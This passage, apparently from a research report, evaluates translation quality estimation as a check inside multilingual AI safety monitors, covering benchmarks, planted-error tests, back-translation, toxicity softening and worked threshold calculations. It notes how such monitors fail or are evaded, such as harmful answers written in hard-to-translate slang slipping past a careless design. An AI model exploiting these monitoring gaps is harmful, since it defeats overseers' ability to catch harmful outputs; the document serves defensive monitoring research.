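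On the recommended measure, Qwen3 235B had the highest F1, 22%, with precision of 17% and recall of 31%. AIP's second entry had precision of 37% and recall of 12%. F1 weights false marks and missed errors equally, but in monitoring, a false mark leads to an unnecessary second translation, while a missed error can leave a threat hidden.

### How close are the models to human annotators?

For a fairer comparison with people, Perrella and colleagues used older test sets in which three different annotators had marked every translation. They treated one set of marks as correct and scored the other two against it in the same way as the models. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

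| | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2022 | English–German, 2023 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 43.6 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Second human | 41.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 39.8 |

The gap is much smaller than in the 2025 evaluation. In Chinese-to-English, the only pair here that translates into English, both models did about as well as the people. This is encouraging for a monitor that translates into English, although Chinese has far more data than most of the languages where monitoring is weakest.

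Matching a human annotator is still a low standard. In Chinese–English, both human annotators had a recall of just under 40%, and Claude had 34%. Some of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends, and some is probably about minor style issues. Annotators may agree more often on errors that reverse a meaning, but the study ignored severity, so it doesn't show this either way.

### Detecting error-free translations

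The closest public test to a translation check is the new WMT (2026) task of detecting error-free segments, which does not allow reference translations. A translation passes only if it has a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors.

WMT shows human annotators the surrounding document and three translations at a time. The annotators count problems of style, register or local convention as errors, along with failures to follow instructions that came with the text, so the standard is stricter than a monitor needs.

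WMT ranks the entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because one of the two labels is likely to be much more common than the other. Suppose a QE model checks 1,000 translations, of which 300 are error-free:

| | Actually error-free | Actually has errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 200 (TP) | 60 (FP) |
| Model rejects | 100 (FN) | 640 (TN) |

The letters stand for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The formula is:

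MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here the numerator is 200 × 640 − 60 × 100 = 122,000. The denominator is √(260 × 300 × 700 × 740), or about 201,000, so the MCC is 0.61. A perfect model would get 1, labels unrelated to the truth get about 0, and a model that is always wrong gets −1.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The model above is 84% accurate, but a model that rejects everything would be 70% accurate. The MCC formula gives 0/0 for a model that rejects everything, which by convention counts as 0. WMT includes such a model as one of its three baselines. The others are a COMET model with a threshold and Bicleaner, a tool for cleaning translation data.

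A model with a higher MCC is not necessarily a safer monitor. Suppose a second model accepts 240 of the error-free translations and 100 faulty ones. Its MCC is 0.64, slightly better than the first model's 0.61, although it accepts 40 more faulty translations. An organisation should therefore look at the number of faulty translations accepted as well as the MCC. WMT plans to report precision and recall, which would make that possible.

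Entries closed on 2 August 2026, and the conference took place on 28 and 29 October. The task page had no results in early December, and searches did not turn up the conference's findings on automatic evaluation. The results should be informative about languages with little data, since the WMT test set includes translations from English into Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. Systems entered in the other two evaluation tasks also take part in this one unless their developers opt out, so the results should cover ordinary QE models with a threshold as well as specialised systems.

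### Nine evaluators and 41,412 directions

WMT covers only a few language pairs each year. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers far more by using FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences that professionals translated into 204 language varieties. Pairing every variety with every other gives 41,412 translation directions. The researchers used nine QE models to score the translations without reference translations, then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

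Because professionals made the translations, the researchers assumed that a good QE model should score them close to 1. No model did so everywhere:

| QE model | Average score | Directions where it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.62 | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 4.1% |
| ReMedy | 0.55 | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.49 | 1.1% |
| M-Prometheus | 0.48 | 4.4% |
| CometKiwi, 2023 version | 0.33 | 0.1% |
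| xCOMET | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| Bicleaner | 0.21 | 0.5% |

In almost half of the directions, the best model beat the next by less than 0.05. In 7,562 directions (18.3%), even the best model's average was below 0.5. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would reject a large share of professional translations there. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend choosing a model and a threshold separately for each direction, and using automatic filters cautiously where every model scores low.

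The test can therefore reveal whether a model would raise too many false alarms, but not whether it would catch a bad translation, because the test contains none. A useless model that scored everything 1 would get the top result in every direction. Lenient scoring may explain some of the results, since the smallest of the three Qwen3 models had the highest average and the largest had the lowest. That is not what one would expect if the scores measured skill at judging translations.

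### Why averaging the models did not help

Ibrahim and colleagues found that combining the scores of all nine models worked much less well than using MetricX alone, which reached 0.62. Averaging the scores gave 0.46, taking the median gave 0.48, and giving the higher-scoring models more weight gave 0.50. The researchers conclude that weaker models dilute the signal from stronger ones.

For the simple average, this result follows from arithmetic. The mean of the nine models' own averages is also 0.46, and a mean can't exceed its highest member. On a test where a higher score always counts as better, averaging will lose to the model that gives the highest scores. Averaging might still help separate good translations from bad ones if the models make different mistakes. The 2025 WMT evaluation did include bad translations, and an ensemble called CollabPlus scored 0.485 on single translations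 there, about the same as CometKiwi and below MetricX-25-QE. So combining models doesn't guarantee a strong check.

A monitor could instead accept a translation only if every model scores it above that model's own threshold, though neither evaluation tested this. It would catch more errors than any of the models alone at the same thresholds, but would also reject more good translations.

### Coverage of the source and of English

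Scores depended strongly on which languages a model's documentation lists as supported. Every model gave its highest average scores when it supported both the source and target languages. When it supported only one, scores were higher if that language was the target. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.65 when it supported only the target language and 0.41 when it supported only the source. For ReMedy, the figures were 0.72 and 0.52.

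A monitor that translates into English will nearly always be in the first position, because every QE model supports English. Relying on this would be risky, because a model that cannot read Swahili may give a translation a high score simply because the English is fluent. The high score would be correct for every sentence in FLORES-200, where all the translations are good, but wrong for a fluent mistranslation. A researcher could test for this without new human work by pairing each Swahili sentence with the English translation of a different sentence and checking whether the score drops.

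Ibrahim and colleagues ran a related test on embedding models, which compare sentences as vectors. The models had to find the right translation of a sentence among the translations of all the others. The best of the four models, Harrier, averaged 0.963 over 6,654 directions, where 1 means it always ranked the right translation first. Such a model could detect, with little compute, that a translator has returned an apology or an unrelated text. However, the wrong candidates were translations of different sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would detect one wrong word in a translation.

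### Quality estimation for 1,600 languages

Alastruey and colleagues report that BLASER 3, the QE model from *Omnilingual MT*, agrees with human ratings several points better than earlier QE models do. The model accepts more than 1,600 source languages, but those ratings cover only 161 language directions.

The same project offers some support for translating into English, since many models can interpret a language with little data far better than they can write it. A test such as English–Maasai, where the translations were often unusable, may therefore underestimate the quality of Maasai–English translation. However, as reported earlier, CometKiwi's scores match human ratings less well when the source is a low-resource language, so a QE model may not be able to judge these translations even if they are better.

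For the rarest languages, machine translation may be too poor for QE to be useful. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that their systems raise the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400. That leaves roughly 1,200 languages that BLASER 3 accepts but models do not yet understand well enough. In those languages, an accurate QE system would reject most translations, and monitoring would require someone who can read the original.

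## Omissions, additions and reversed meanings

Most translation errors are tolerable in safety monitoring, but some are dangerous because they could change the monitor's verdict, such as a dropped "not", a missing warning, a changed number, a softened threat or an invented sentence. Under the MQM weights, a translation that omits a threat (−5) can still score higher than a clumsy one that omits nothing (−6). Researchers have therefore tested QE on meaning errors separately, usually by planting them in good translations.

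### How ordinary QE models score meaning errors

In 2022, WMT planted errors in translated news. Some translations gained or lost content, and others had a wrong name, a wrong number or a reversed meaning. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about fast-growing wages became an English one about "rapidly lower domestic wages".

About 5.5% of the translations contained a planted error. A QE model trained on ordinary quality ratings flagged the 5.5% it scored lowest, which caught 15.7% of the errors for English–German and 12.4% for English–Portuguese. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 5.5%. A model trained on errors planted in the same way caught 90%, but WMT warned that such training makes the task easy.

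*ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) presents ContraTICO, a set of translations with planted errors that shows which types of error QE models detect. It starts from 971 English sentences, mostly about COVID-19, with good translations into five languages. GPT-4o changed each translation in eight ways. Five of the changes are minor: a misspelling, a new word order, a synonym, a stronger or weaker adjective, and an added detail that was already obvious. The other three are critical: an addition that changes the meaning, an omission, and an alteration such as a reversed negation or an opposite word.

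The table gives the average penalty from MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25, for five of the eight changes:

| Change | Spanish | French | Hindi | Tagalog | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling (minor) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Synonym (minor) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Addition (critical) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Omission (critical) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
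| Alteration (critical) | 6.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

MetricX gave alterations the largest penalty in every language, which is encouraging for monitoring that needs to catch reversed meanings. It was poor at detecting additions, which it penalised less than synonyms in every language except Hindi. In Spanish, a threshold of 3 points would reject the average synonym and accept the average harmful addition. Some of the penalties for synonyms may have been justified, however. One synonym replaced the French term for hay fever, *rhume des foins*, with *rhume des prés*, which is not the usual name.

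### Models trained to find critical errors

Another option is to train or prompt a model to judge whether a translation contains a critical error. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, compared models on this task using three English–German datasets. In WMT's 2021 data, annotators marked errors that a translation system had made. WMT's 2022 data contains the planted errors described above. SynCED-EnDe, from 2025, also contains planted errors, which people checked, and half of its translations are faulty.

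These are the MCC scores for some of the models:

| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, an encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini, short prompt | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o was almost perfect on the planted errors in SynCED-EnDe but scored only 0.33 on the real errors from 2021, below the much smaller XLM-R. An organisation that tested its translation check only on planted errors could badly overestimate how well the check detects real ones.

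Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o mini's score by 0.49 on the 2022 data but only 0.21 on the 2021 data. Over 90% of the training examples came from the 2022 set, so the model may mainly have learned how WMT planted its errors. Chopra and colleagues attribute the high 2022 scores to clearer cues in the labels, which fits this explanation. The 2022 English–German data contains no examples in WMT's category for reversed meanings, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model would catch them.

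The prompt also affects how well models detect errors. The longer prompts included an instruction to answer "no error" when unsure. With one of these, gpt-oss-120b's F1 for finding critical errors in the 2021 data fell from 0.55 to 0.17, although the prompt differed in other ways too. For safety monitoring, it would usually be better to report an error when unsure. The study tested only English-to-German translation and models from 2025 or earlier.

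Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested many more languages. He trained EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to compare English manuals for farm machinery with their translations into 24 European languages. The test contained 5,332 planted errors, which changed a number or a unit, replaced a word with its opposite, weakened "must" to "should" or "may", or removed a negation or a condition.

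The trained checker found 91% of the errors, including 98% of the removed negations, and flagged only 3.4% of the unmodified translations. Despite this low alert rate, only one of the 20 alerts that Oksanen examined on unmodified Finnish text identified a real difference. Ten of the others arose because the checker treated *tulee*, a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, as "should". The training examples differed from correct translations by a single planted change, whereas human translators often restructure whole sentences.

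The checker also did poorly on changes unlike those in its training data. It never detected a torque unit changed from Nm to N, and it detected between 4% and 55% of numbers made ten times smaller, depending on the training run. A simple program that compared numbers and units found every planted error of those two types. But it also flagged 38% of harmless rewrites, such as a different thousands separator, so a monitor would need to adapt it to each language's number formats.

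### Checking a translation with questions

AskQE, the method for which Ki and colleagues built ContraTICO, tests whether a translation gives the same answers as its source. It was designed for English speakers who can't read the translation, and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English source, and a small classifier removes any that the source contradicts.
2. Llama 3 70B uses the remaining facts to write questions about the source, about three per sentence.
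3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

In Ki and colleagues' example, the source gives the survival time of the COVID-19 virus as up to 24 hours on cardboard and up to 3 days on plastic. The French translation has "24 minutes" instead of "24 hours". AskQE produces these answers:

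| Question | From the source | From the back-translation | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the virus last on cardboard? | 24 hours | 24 minutes | 0.5 |
| How long does it last on plastic? | 3 days | 3 days | 1 |

The first pair of answers makes the mistake obvious, but the average score is 0.75. In a separate set of real translations, those with only the most trivial errors averaged 0.736, so a threshold on the average could easily accept this translation. A monitor would do better to use the lowest-scoring pair of answers. For the Swahili threat from earlier sections, it could ask what will happen if the man speaks again, and the two answers, "hit him" and "wait", would not match.

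On ContraTICO, AskQE separated misspellings from alterations well, with average overlaps of 0.815 and 0.496. It was much less effective on additions. In one comparison, harmful additions scored 0.809 and harmless ones 0.814, while omissions scored 0.746. Ki and colleagues conclude that AskQE can detect harmful additions, but a gap of 0.005 is too small to sort individual translations. AskQE is weak on additions because all its questions are about the source. Writing questions from the translation as well might help, since the source would not contain an answer to a question about an invented sentence.

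### AskQE on real translation errors

Ki and colleagues also tested AskQE on BioMQM, a set of biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. In a simulation, the correct decision was to reject any translation with a major or critical error and accept the rest. Decisions based on AskQE were correct 75.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for xCOMET, 59.6% for MetricX and 68.9% for a method that measures how similar the back-translation is to the source.

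Details in the appendix suggest that AskQE accepted nearly everything, which would make this result less of a success than it appears. According to the appendix, 2,102 of the set's 2,126 major errors and 138 of its 141 critical errors were in translations where AskQE disagreed with the human decision. That decision was always to reject, so AskQE must have accepted those translations, provided both tables count errors in the same way.

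A version of AskQE that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed was 74.2% accurate. AskQE generates an average of 3.4 questions per translation, so this version could have rejected very few translations. Its accuracy was probably high because most translations had no serious error. The share of serious errors caught would be more useful for a monitor, and it seems to have been close to zero at this threshold. The individual answers could still help a reviewer, as in the example about cardboard.

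AskQE would also need changes before a monitor could use it on a Swahili answer translated into English. The questions would have to come from the Swahili, and the answers would be in two languages. Ki and colleagues found that comparing answers across languages worked worse. For Spanish, the similarity scores for misspellings and alterations were 0.263 and 0.232, compared with 0.916 and 0.762 when all the answers were in English. Translating the English back into Swahili would put every answer in one language, but then the monitor would need a model that answers questions well in Swahili.

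AskQE is also slow. Checking 971 sentences took 76 minutes on eight graphics cards, plus 20 minutes to extract the facts, while MetricX needed two minutes on one card. Ki and colleagues suggest using AskQE only on translations that get a low QE score. That would save time but miss errors in translations whose QE scores are too high.

### When back-translation repairs the error

AskQE can't find an error that disappears when Google Translate turns the translation back into English. Ki and colleagues used GPT-4 to check how often this happened. On average, 88% of the harmful additions, 87% of the omissions and 90% of the alterations were still identifiable in the back-translated English, so roughly one critical error in eight was lost before AskQE compared any answers.

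Oksanen's experiment shows how this problem can get worse. Besides the checker, he trained a second copy of EuroLLM to translate the manuals back into English, then tested whether the planted errors were still visible. A monitor's translator has a similar task, since it must preserve unexpected content from the foreign text in the English.

| Planted error | Visible in English before training | Visible after training |
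|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Opposite word | 70% | 60% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% |
| Weakened obligation | 94% | 30% |

Training on the manuals made the translator more likely to write what manuals usually contain. In one case, the English original required people to collect used oil, but the altered Estonian version only recommended it. The trained translator restored the "must". It did the same for 62% of all weakened obligations, compared with 3% before training. The effect was strongest in passages that resembled the training text, but it also appeared in new ones.

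The translator's average COMET score on unmodified text rose from 80.0 to 84.9. COMET compared its output with the original English manuals, so reproducing familiar sentences raised the score. On text unlike the training manuals, the score rose by less than a point, and the share of translations that an automatic judge rated equivalent in meaning fell from 80.5% to 67.8%. Oksanen did not test whether a QE model without a reference would have detected the restored words.

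The same thing could happen if an organisation trained a translator on a chatbot's ordinary answers. Suppose the chatbot usually warns people not to exceed the stated dose of a medicine, but one Swahili answer leaves out the "not". A translator trained on thousands of examples of the normal warning might put the "not" back, and the monitor would receive a safe answer. An organisation could test for this by planting reversed warnings in Swahili answers and checking whether the translations preserve them.

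Back-translation still has some value for human readers. Oksanen cites an experiment in which it helped physicians catch a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than QE did. But in another experiment he cites, with 52 users, back-translation increased people's confidence without improving their translations.

### Literal, fluent and shortened translations

A translation can also fail because it follows the source too closely. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examined social media posts, where slang and cultural references often make a word-for-word translation wrong. In 29.4% of the validation samples, xCOMET gave a high score to a poor translation. Translations with more severe errors scored higher than those with less severe ones, by 7.0% on CometKiwi and 30.8% on xCOMET.

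According to the paper, this happens because literal translations keep the most overlap with the source, which these metrics reward. The Bengali version of MultiJail mistranslates "hot-wire" as heating a car, which may be an error of this kind. A monitor that uses these metrics to check slang-filled text might therefore rate some of the worst translations highest.

High scores can also hide confusion about who did what. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) translated short texts that each referred to a single entity and checked whether the translations still did. Some of the systems with the best COMET-QE scores often produced translations in which one entity seemed to be two or more. In a chain of thought about a particular person, such an error could make it unclear whom the model planned to deceive.

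Length causes a different problem. *Penalizing Length* (2025) defines the bias of a QE model for translations of length l as:

bias(l) = average predicted score − true quality

A negative bias means the model underrates translations of that length. The paper found that, among translations of equal quality, the bias usually became more negative as length increased. For example, if two translations both deserve 80 but the model gives the short one 78 and the long one 70 (invented figures), a threshold of 75 would reject only the long one.

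This could make a monitor send too many long answers for a second check. It could also make omissions harder to detect, because a translation that leaves out a sentence is shorter. The model should lower the score for the missing content, but the length bias would raise it slightly.

### Toxicity added or removed by translation

To measure toxicity added by translation, Alastruey and colleagues compared the raw scores that their classifier OmniTOX gave the source and the translation. Because OmniTOX may score one language higher than another, they first subtracted its average score for harmless sentences in each language:

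change in toxicity = (translation score − English average) − (source score − Swahili average)

This version of the formula is for translation from Swahili into English. Suppose, using invented figures, that harmless sentences average −3 in Swahili and −2 in English, and that an insult scores 1 in Swahili but its translation scores −1. The change is (−1 + 2) − (1 + 3) = −3, so the translation is much milder than the original.

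Alastruey and colleagues looked for increases in toxicity above a threshold. They conclude that their systems and the two comparison systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. But their test would not count the softened insult in this example. A monitor could use the same formula to look for large decreases, which would require a classifier that works on Swahili. That classifier could also flag the original directly, so the comparison would mainly help by warning reviewers not to trust the English.

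Translation can also soften harmful text. Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o mini did this with Singlish comments. Yet *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini was the most effective model tested at translating Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil while keeping the toxicity. The paper's method gives the model example translations and has people review the process, so better instructions may reduce softening. According to the paper, translation may still lose implicit toxicity, which depends on context.

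The closest thing to a test of QE on harmful source text is the comparison on MultiJail, where CometKiwi agreed only weakly with native speakers about requests translated from English. No published test appears to measure whether QE scores fall when a translator softens a harmful answer while translating it into English. WMT's 2021 data counts deleted toxicity as a critical error, but Chopra and colleagues do not give separate scores for it. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) uses Arabic tweets about mental health as its case study, and these are closer to the text a safety monitor would check than news or farm manuals are.

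WMT already offers a way to run such a test. Each year it invites researchers to submit challenge sets, collections of translations designed to expose the weaknesses of automatic scorers. ACES, an earlier set, tests translation accuracy. The organisers add the sets to the main evaluation, and the participating systems score them. A safety team could submit pairs of English translations of the same Swahili threat, one accurate and one softened, and count how often each QE model scores the softened version higher.

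## A monitor with a translation check, worked through in numbers

A monitor with a translation check lets an English classifier decide only when the translation has a high QE score. Every other answer goes to a second reader, which could be another translator followed by the classifier, a guard model that reads the original language, or a bilingual person. No published study appears to have tested this proposed design on harmful text.

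The translation industry already does something similar. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes production systems that accept a machine translation if its QE score is high enough and otherwise pass it to a stronger model for correction. Those systems are designed to raise average quality, while a safety monitor has to find a few harmful answers among many harmless ones.

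### The basic example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. The translator badly translates 15% of the harmful answers and 15% of the harmless ones. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers that have a good translation and 40% of those that have a bad one. Without a translation check, the classifier catches 85 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.4 = 82.5 of the 100 harmful answers.

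Now add a QE model that flags 60% of bad translations and 10% of good ones, and a second reader that catches 95% of the harmful answers it receives:

| Translation | What happens | Harmful answers | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | classifier decides | 76.5 | 68.85 |
| Good | second reader decides | 8.5 | 8.08 |
| Bad | classifier decides | 6.0 | 2.40 |
| Bad | second reader decides | 9.0 | 8.55 |
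| Total | | 100 | 87.88 |

The monitor now catches 87.9, which is 5.4 more than before. This requires 1,750 reviews, because QE flags 900 of the 1,500 bad translations and 850 of the 8,500 good ones.

The extra reading alone accounts for 2.2 of that 5.4 gain, because the monitor would catch 84.7 if the second reader received 1,750 answers at random. Selecting the answers with QE accounts for the other 3.2.

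QE helps by directing more reviews to bad translations, where they are more useful. A review raises the chance of catching a harmful answer from 40% to 95% if the translation is bad, but only from 90% to 95% if it is good. Catching one more harmful answer takes about 326 reviews with QE, compared with 800 if answers are chosen at random. Either way, only about one in 100 reviewed answers is harmful, so human reviewers would need to stay alert while reading a lot of harmless text.

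### What to do with a low score

A low score means that the monitor has no reliable English version of the answer, and is not evidence that the answer is safe. A careless design might let the answer through anyway, for example by skipping the classifier when there is no usable translation. In the basic example, such a monitor would catch only 71.3 harmful answers, 11 fewer than with no translation check. It would also let through any answer that an LLM translator refused to translate. Anyone who could get the model to answer in hard-to-translate slang could avoid monitoring.

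The second reader also has to catch at least 64% of the harmful answers that QE sends for review, because the classifier alone would have caught 11.25 of those 17.5 answers. A lower rate makes the monitor worse. The LLM judge in the joint testing exercise would have fallen short in Japanese, where it missed 53% of unacceptable answers, although current judges may do better.

One safeguard is to run the classifier on every translation and keep its flags, whatever the QE score. The second reader then only has to check low-scoring answers that the classifier passed, and a weak second reader can't cancel a correct flag. If the classifier and the second reader make independent mistakes, this raises the total in the basic example from 87.9 to 88.4.

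Retranslation takes the fewest resources of any kind of review, and is the only kind that researchers have tested with QE in this way. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used a translation model with 7 billion parameters and sent its lowest-scoring translations to a model ten times larger. When people rated translations of 500 English texts into Spanish and Japanese, the combined system did about as well as the large model alone while using it for 30% to 50% of the texts. In automatic tests, choosing texts by length or by the small model's confidence worked little better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

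However, the large model's translation scored better than the small one's on only 43% of individual texts. A monitor therefore can't assume that a second translation has fixed the problem. If the new translation also scores low, the answer should go to a guard model or a person.

### Changing the inputs

The next table shows the results for different shares of bad translations and different levels of QE accuracy. The last column gives the result when the second reader receives the same number of answers, chosen at random.

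| Case | Reviews | No check | QE check | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1,750 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 84.7 |
| 50% bad translations, weaker QE | 2,500 | 65.0 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| 50% bad translations, same QE as the basic example | 3,500 | 65.0 | 81.8 | 75.5 |
| 40% of harmful answers badly translated, 15% overall | 1,750 | 70.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

The weaker QE model flags 30% of bad translations and 20% of good ones. This could happen with a low-resource language, where the translator and the QE model may both perform poorly. The check catches 8.8 more harmful answers than no check, but random review would catch 7.5 more. An organisation might reasonably skip QE and spend the money on more review.

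This happens because QE is weak, not because many translations are bad. If half of the translations are bad but QE is as accurate as in the basic example, the check beats random review by 6.3, so a good QE model is more valuable when the translator is poor.

The largest advantage, 9.1, comes when harmful answers are harder to translate than harmless ones. QE flags the same number of translations as in the basic example, but more of the bad translations now hide harmful content. This could easily happen in practice, since translators sometimes soften slang and insults.

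### Which of these numbers researchers have measured

QE accuracy is the best-measured input, though it has mostly been measured on ordinary text. Garland and Berger calculated how well three QE models separated translations with errors from those without, using 2023 translations from Chinese into English and from English into German. The AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.83.

We can compare these results with the examples above if we assume that the scores of good and bad translations follow two bell curves of equal width. Flagging 60% of bad translations and 10% of good ones then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86, and flagging 30% of bad ones and 20% of good ones corresponds to about 0.59. The measured values fall between these two, so the basic example is slightly optimistic.

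QE also did worse on the output of better translators. For Chinese-to-English translation, MetricX's 2023 version had an AUC of 0.81 on the weakest of three systems and 0.72 on the strongest. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found that QE scores follow the quality of weaker systems more closely than that of the best one. Upgrading the translator should leave fewer bad translations, but the remaining ones may be harder for QE to detect.

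With an AUC of 0.72, a QE model that flags 10% of good translations would flag only about a third of the bad ones. In the basic example, the monitor would then catch 85.7 harmful answers with 1,350 reviews, compared with 84.2 at random.

The other inputs are less certain. Bell and colleagues measured how well English classifiers rank translated comments, but not separately for good and bad translations, so the 90% and 40% have no direct source. The share of bad translations varies greatly. Native speakers gave low ratings to about 4% of MultiJail's translations out of English, while almost all of WMT's Maasai translations were poor. The input with the largest effect in the table is how much more often translators fail on harmful model answers than on harmless ones, and there appears to be no published figure for it. An organisation could estimate this input by asking bilingual people to check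 the translations of a few hundred answers of each kind.

### When the parts fail together

The calculations so far assume that QE and the classifier make independent mistakes on bad translations. In practice, both may miss a translation that softens a single slang term, because the English stays fluent and contains nothing for the classifier to flag.

Suppose half of the bad translations in the basic example are garbled and half are fluent but too mild. QE flags all the garbled ones and 20% of the mild ones, so its overall rate is still 60%. The classifier catches the harm in 75% of the garbled ones and 5% of the mild ones, so its overall rate is still 40%. The monitor now catches 85.8 harmful answers instead of 87.9, and its lead over random review shrinks from 3.2 to 1.1. Testing QE and the classifier separately would not reveal this, because the averages have not changed.

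QE may also be worse at finding bad translations of harmful text than of other text. In the case where 40% of harmful answers are badly translated, suppose QE flags only 20% of those translations but still flags 60% of the bad translations of harmless answers. The monitor then catches 74.7, compared with 74.3 from random review. Its advantage falls from 9.1 to 0.4, although QE's overall accuracy on bad translations is nearly the same.

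Translation and QE can share mistakes even when they use different models, because those models may have been trained on similar text and miss the same slang. Testing the whole monitor would require harmful answers written by native speakers and a record of which ones passed every stage.

### Setting a threshold for each language

An organisation can choose a threshold based on the risk it will accept instead of starting from a review budget. Garland and Berger find the threshold that leaves no more than the permitted number of faulty translations unreviewed, then count how many translations need review.

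In the basic example, 600 bad translations go unreviewed, or 6 per 100 answers. To reduce this to 3 per 100, QE would have to flag 80% of the bad translations. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would also flag 24% of the good ones. The monitor would catch 90.1 harmful answers instead of 87.9, but reviews would rise from 1,750 to about 3,270.

Classifier confidence, like a QE score, can mean different things in different languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial classifiers 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. The system acted on an answer if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise sent the request to a person. With OpenAI's classifier, it handled 59% of English requests automatically, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Many of the requests it sent to people already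 had the right answer.

Translating the requests into English raised those shares to 58% in Swahili and 57% in Javanese. But among the Swahili requests that OpenAI's classifier handled automatically, the share it got wrong also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. Translation can make a classifier more confident without making its accepted answers more reliable, so a monitor should still check the translation when the classifier is confident about the English text.

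Fitting a separate threshold for each language requires care when samples are small. When Yao and colleagues chose thresholds that met a 5% error limit on one half of the data, about half of those thresholds exceeded the limit on the rest. A stricter statistical test avoided most such failures by requiring 90% confidence that a threshold's error was within 5%, but often no threshold passed. With 300 labelled examples per language, a threshold passed in 63% of cases for Microsoft's classifier and 55% for Perplexity's. For OpenAI's, one passed in only 18% of cases, even with 500 examples.

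### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that meets a chosen error rate on average, whatever model produced the scores. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the labelled examples and the new cases come from the same mix of text.

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, applied the method to a classifier that sorts African news by topic. The classifier kept every topic that was likely enough and labelled an article automatically only if one topic remained. It was meant to keep the correct topic 90% of the time. A single threshold for all 16 languages met this target overall but kept the correct topic only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Using a separate threshold for each language brought them all to between 89% and 91%, but raised the share of Somali articles sent to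 people from 9.5% to 42.9%.

A translation check could use the same idea to guarantee how many bad translations it flags. An organisation would collect n bad translations from Swahili and sort their QE scores from lowest to highest. To flag at least 90% of new bad translations on average, it would use the score in position k as the threshold and flag everything at or below it:

k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

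With 99 bad translations, k is 90. If 15% of translations are bad, bilingual people would have to check about 660 to find those 99. Nobody appears to have tested this in a safety monitor.

The guarantee does not make the QE model more accurate. Under the bell-curve assumption, the QE model in the basic example would have to flag 40% of good translations to catch 90% of bad ones, which means 4,750 reviews. With the weaker model and 50% bad translations, catching 90% would take about 8,660 reviews out of 10,000 answers, so it would be simpler to have the second reader check everything.

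It also matters which translations the guarantee covers. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, used conformal prediction to put a range around each score from COMET, which uses a reference translation. For a score ŷ with estimated uncertainty δ, the range is:

ŷ − qδ to ŷ + qδ

The labelled data determine q. For example, a score of 80 with δ = 5 and q = 2 gives a range of 70 to 90. A cautious monitor could accept a translation only if the bottom of its range was above the threshold. One common way to estimate uncertainty produced ranges that contained the human score only 24% of the time. Conformal prediction raised this to 90% by making the ranges eight times wider.

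That 90% was an average over all translations. For the worst ones, the ranges contained the human score less than half the time. Using a separate q for each language pair fixed the differences between languages. Grouping translations by predicted quality only partly fixed the problem with the worst ones, because the metric often put them in the wrong group. Setting the threshold from bad translations alone, as in the Swahili example, avoids this because the guarantee then applies to them specifically.

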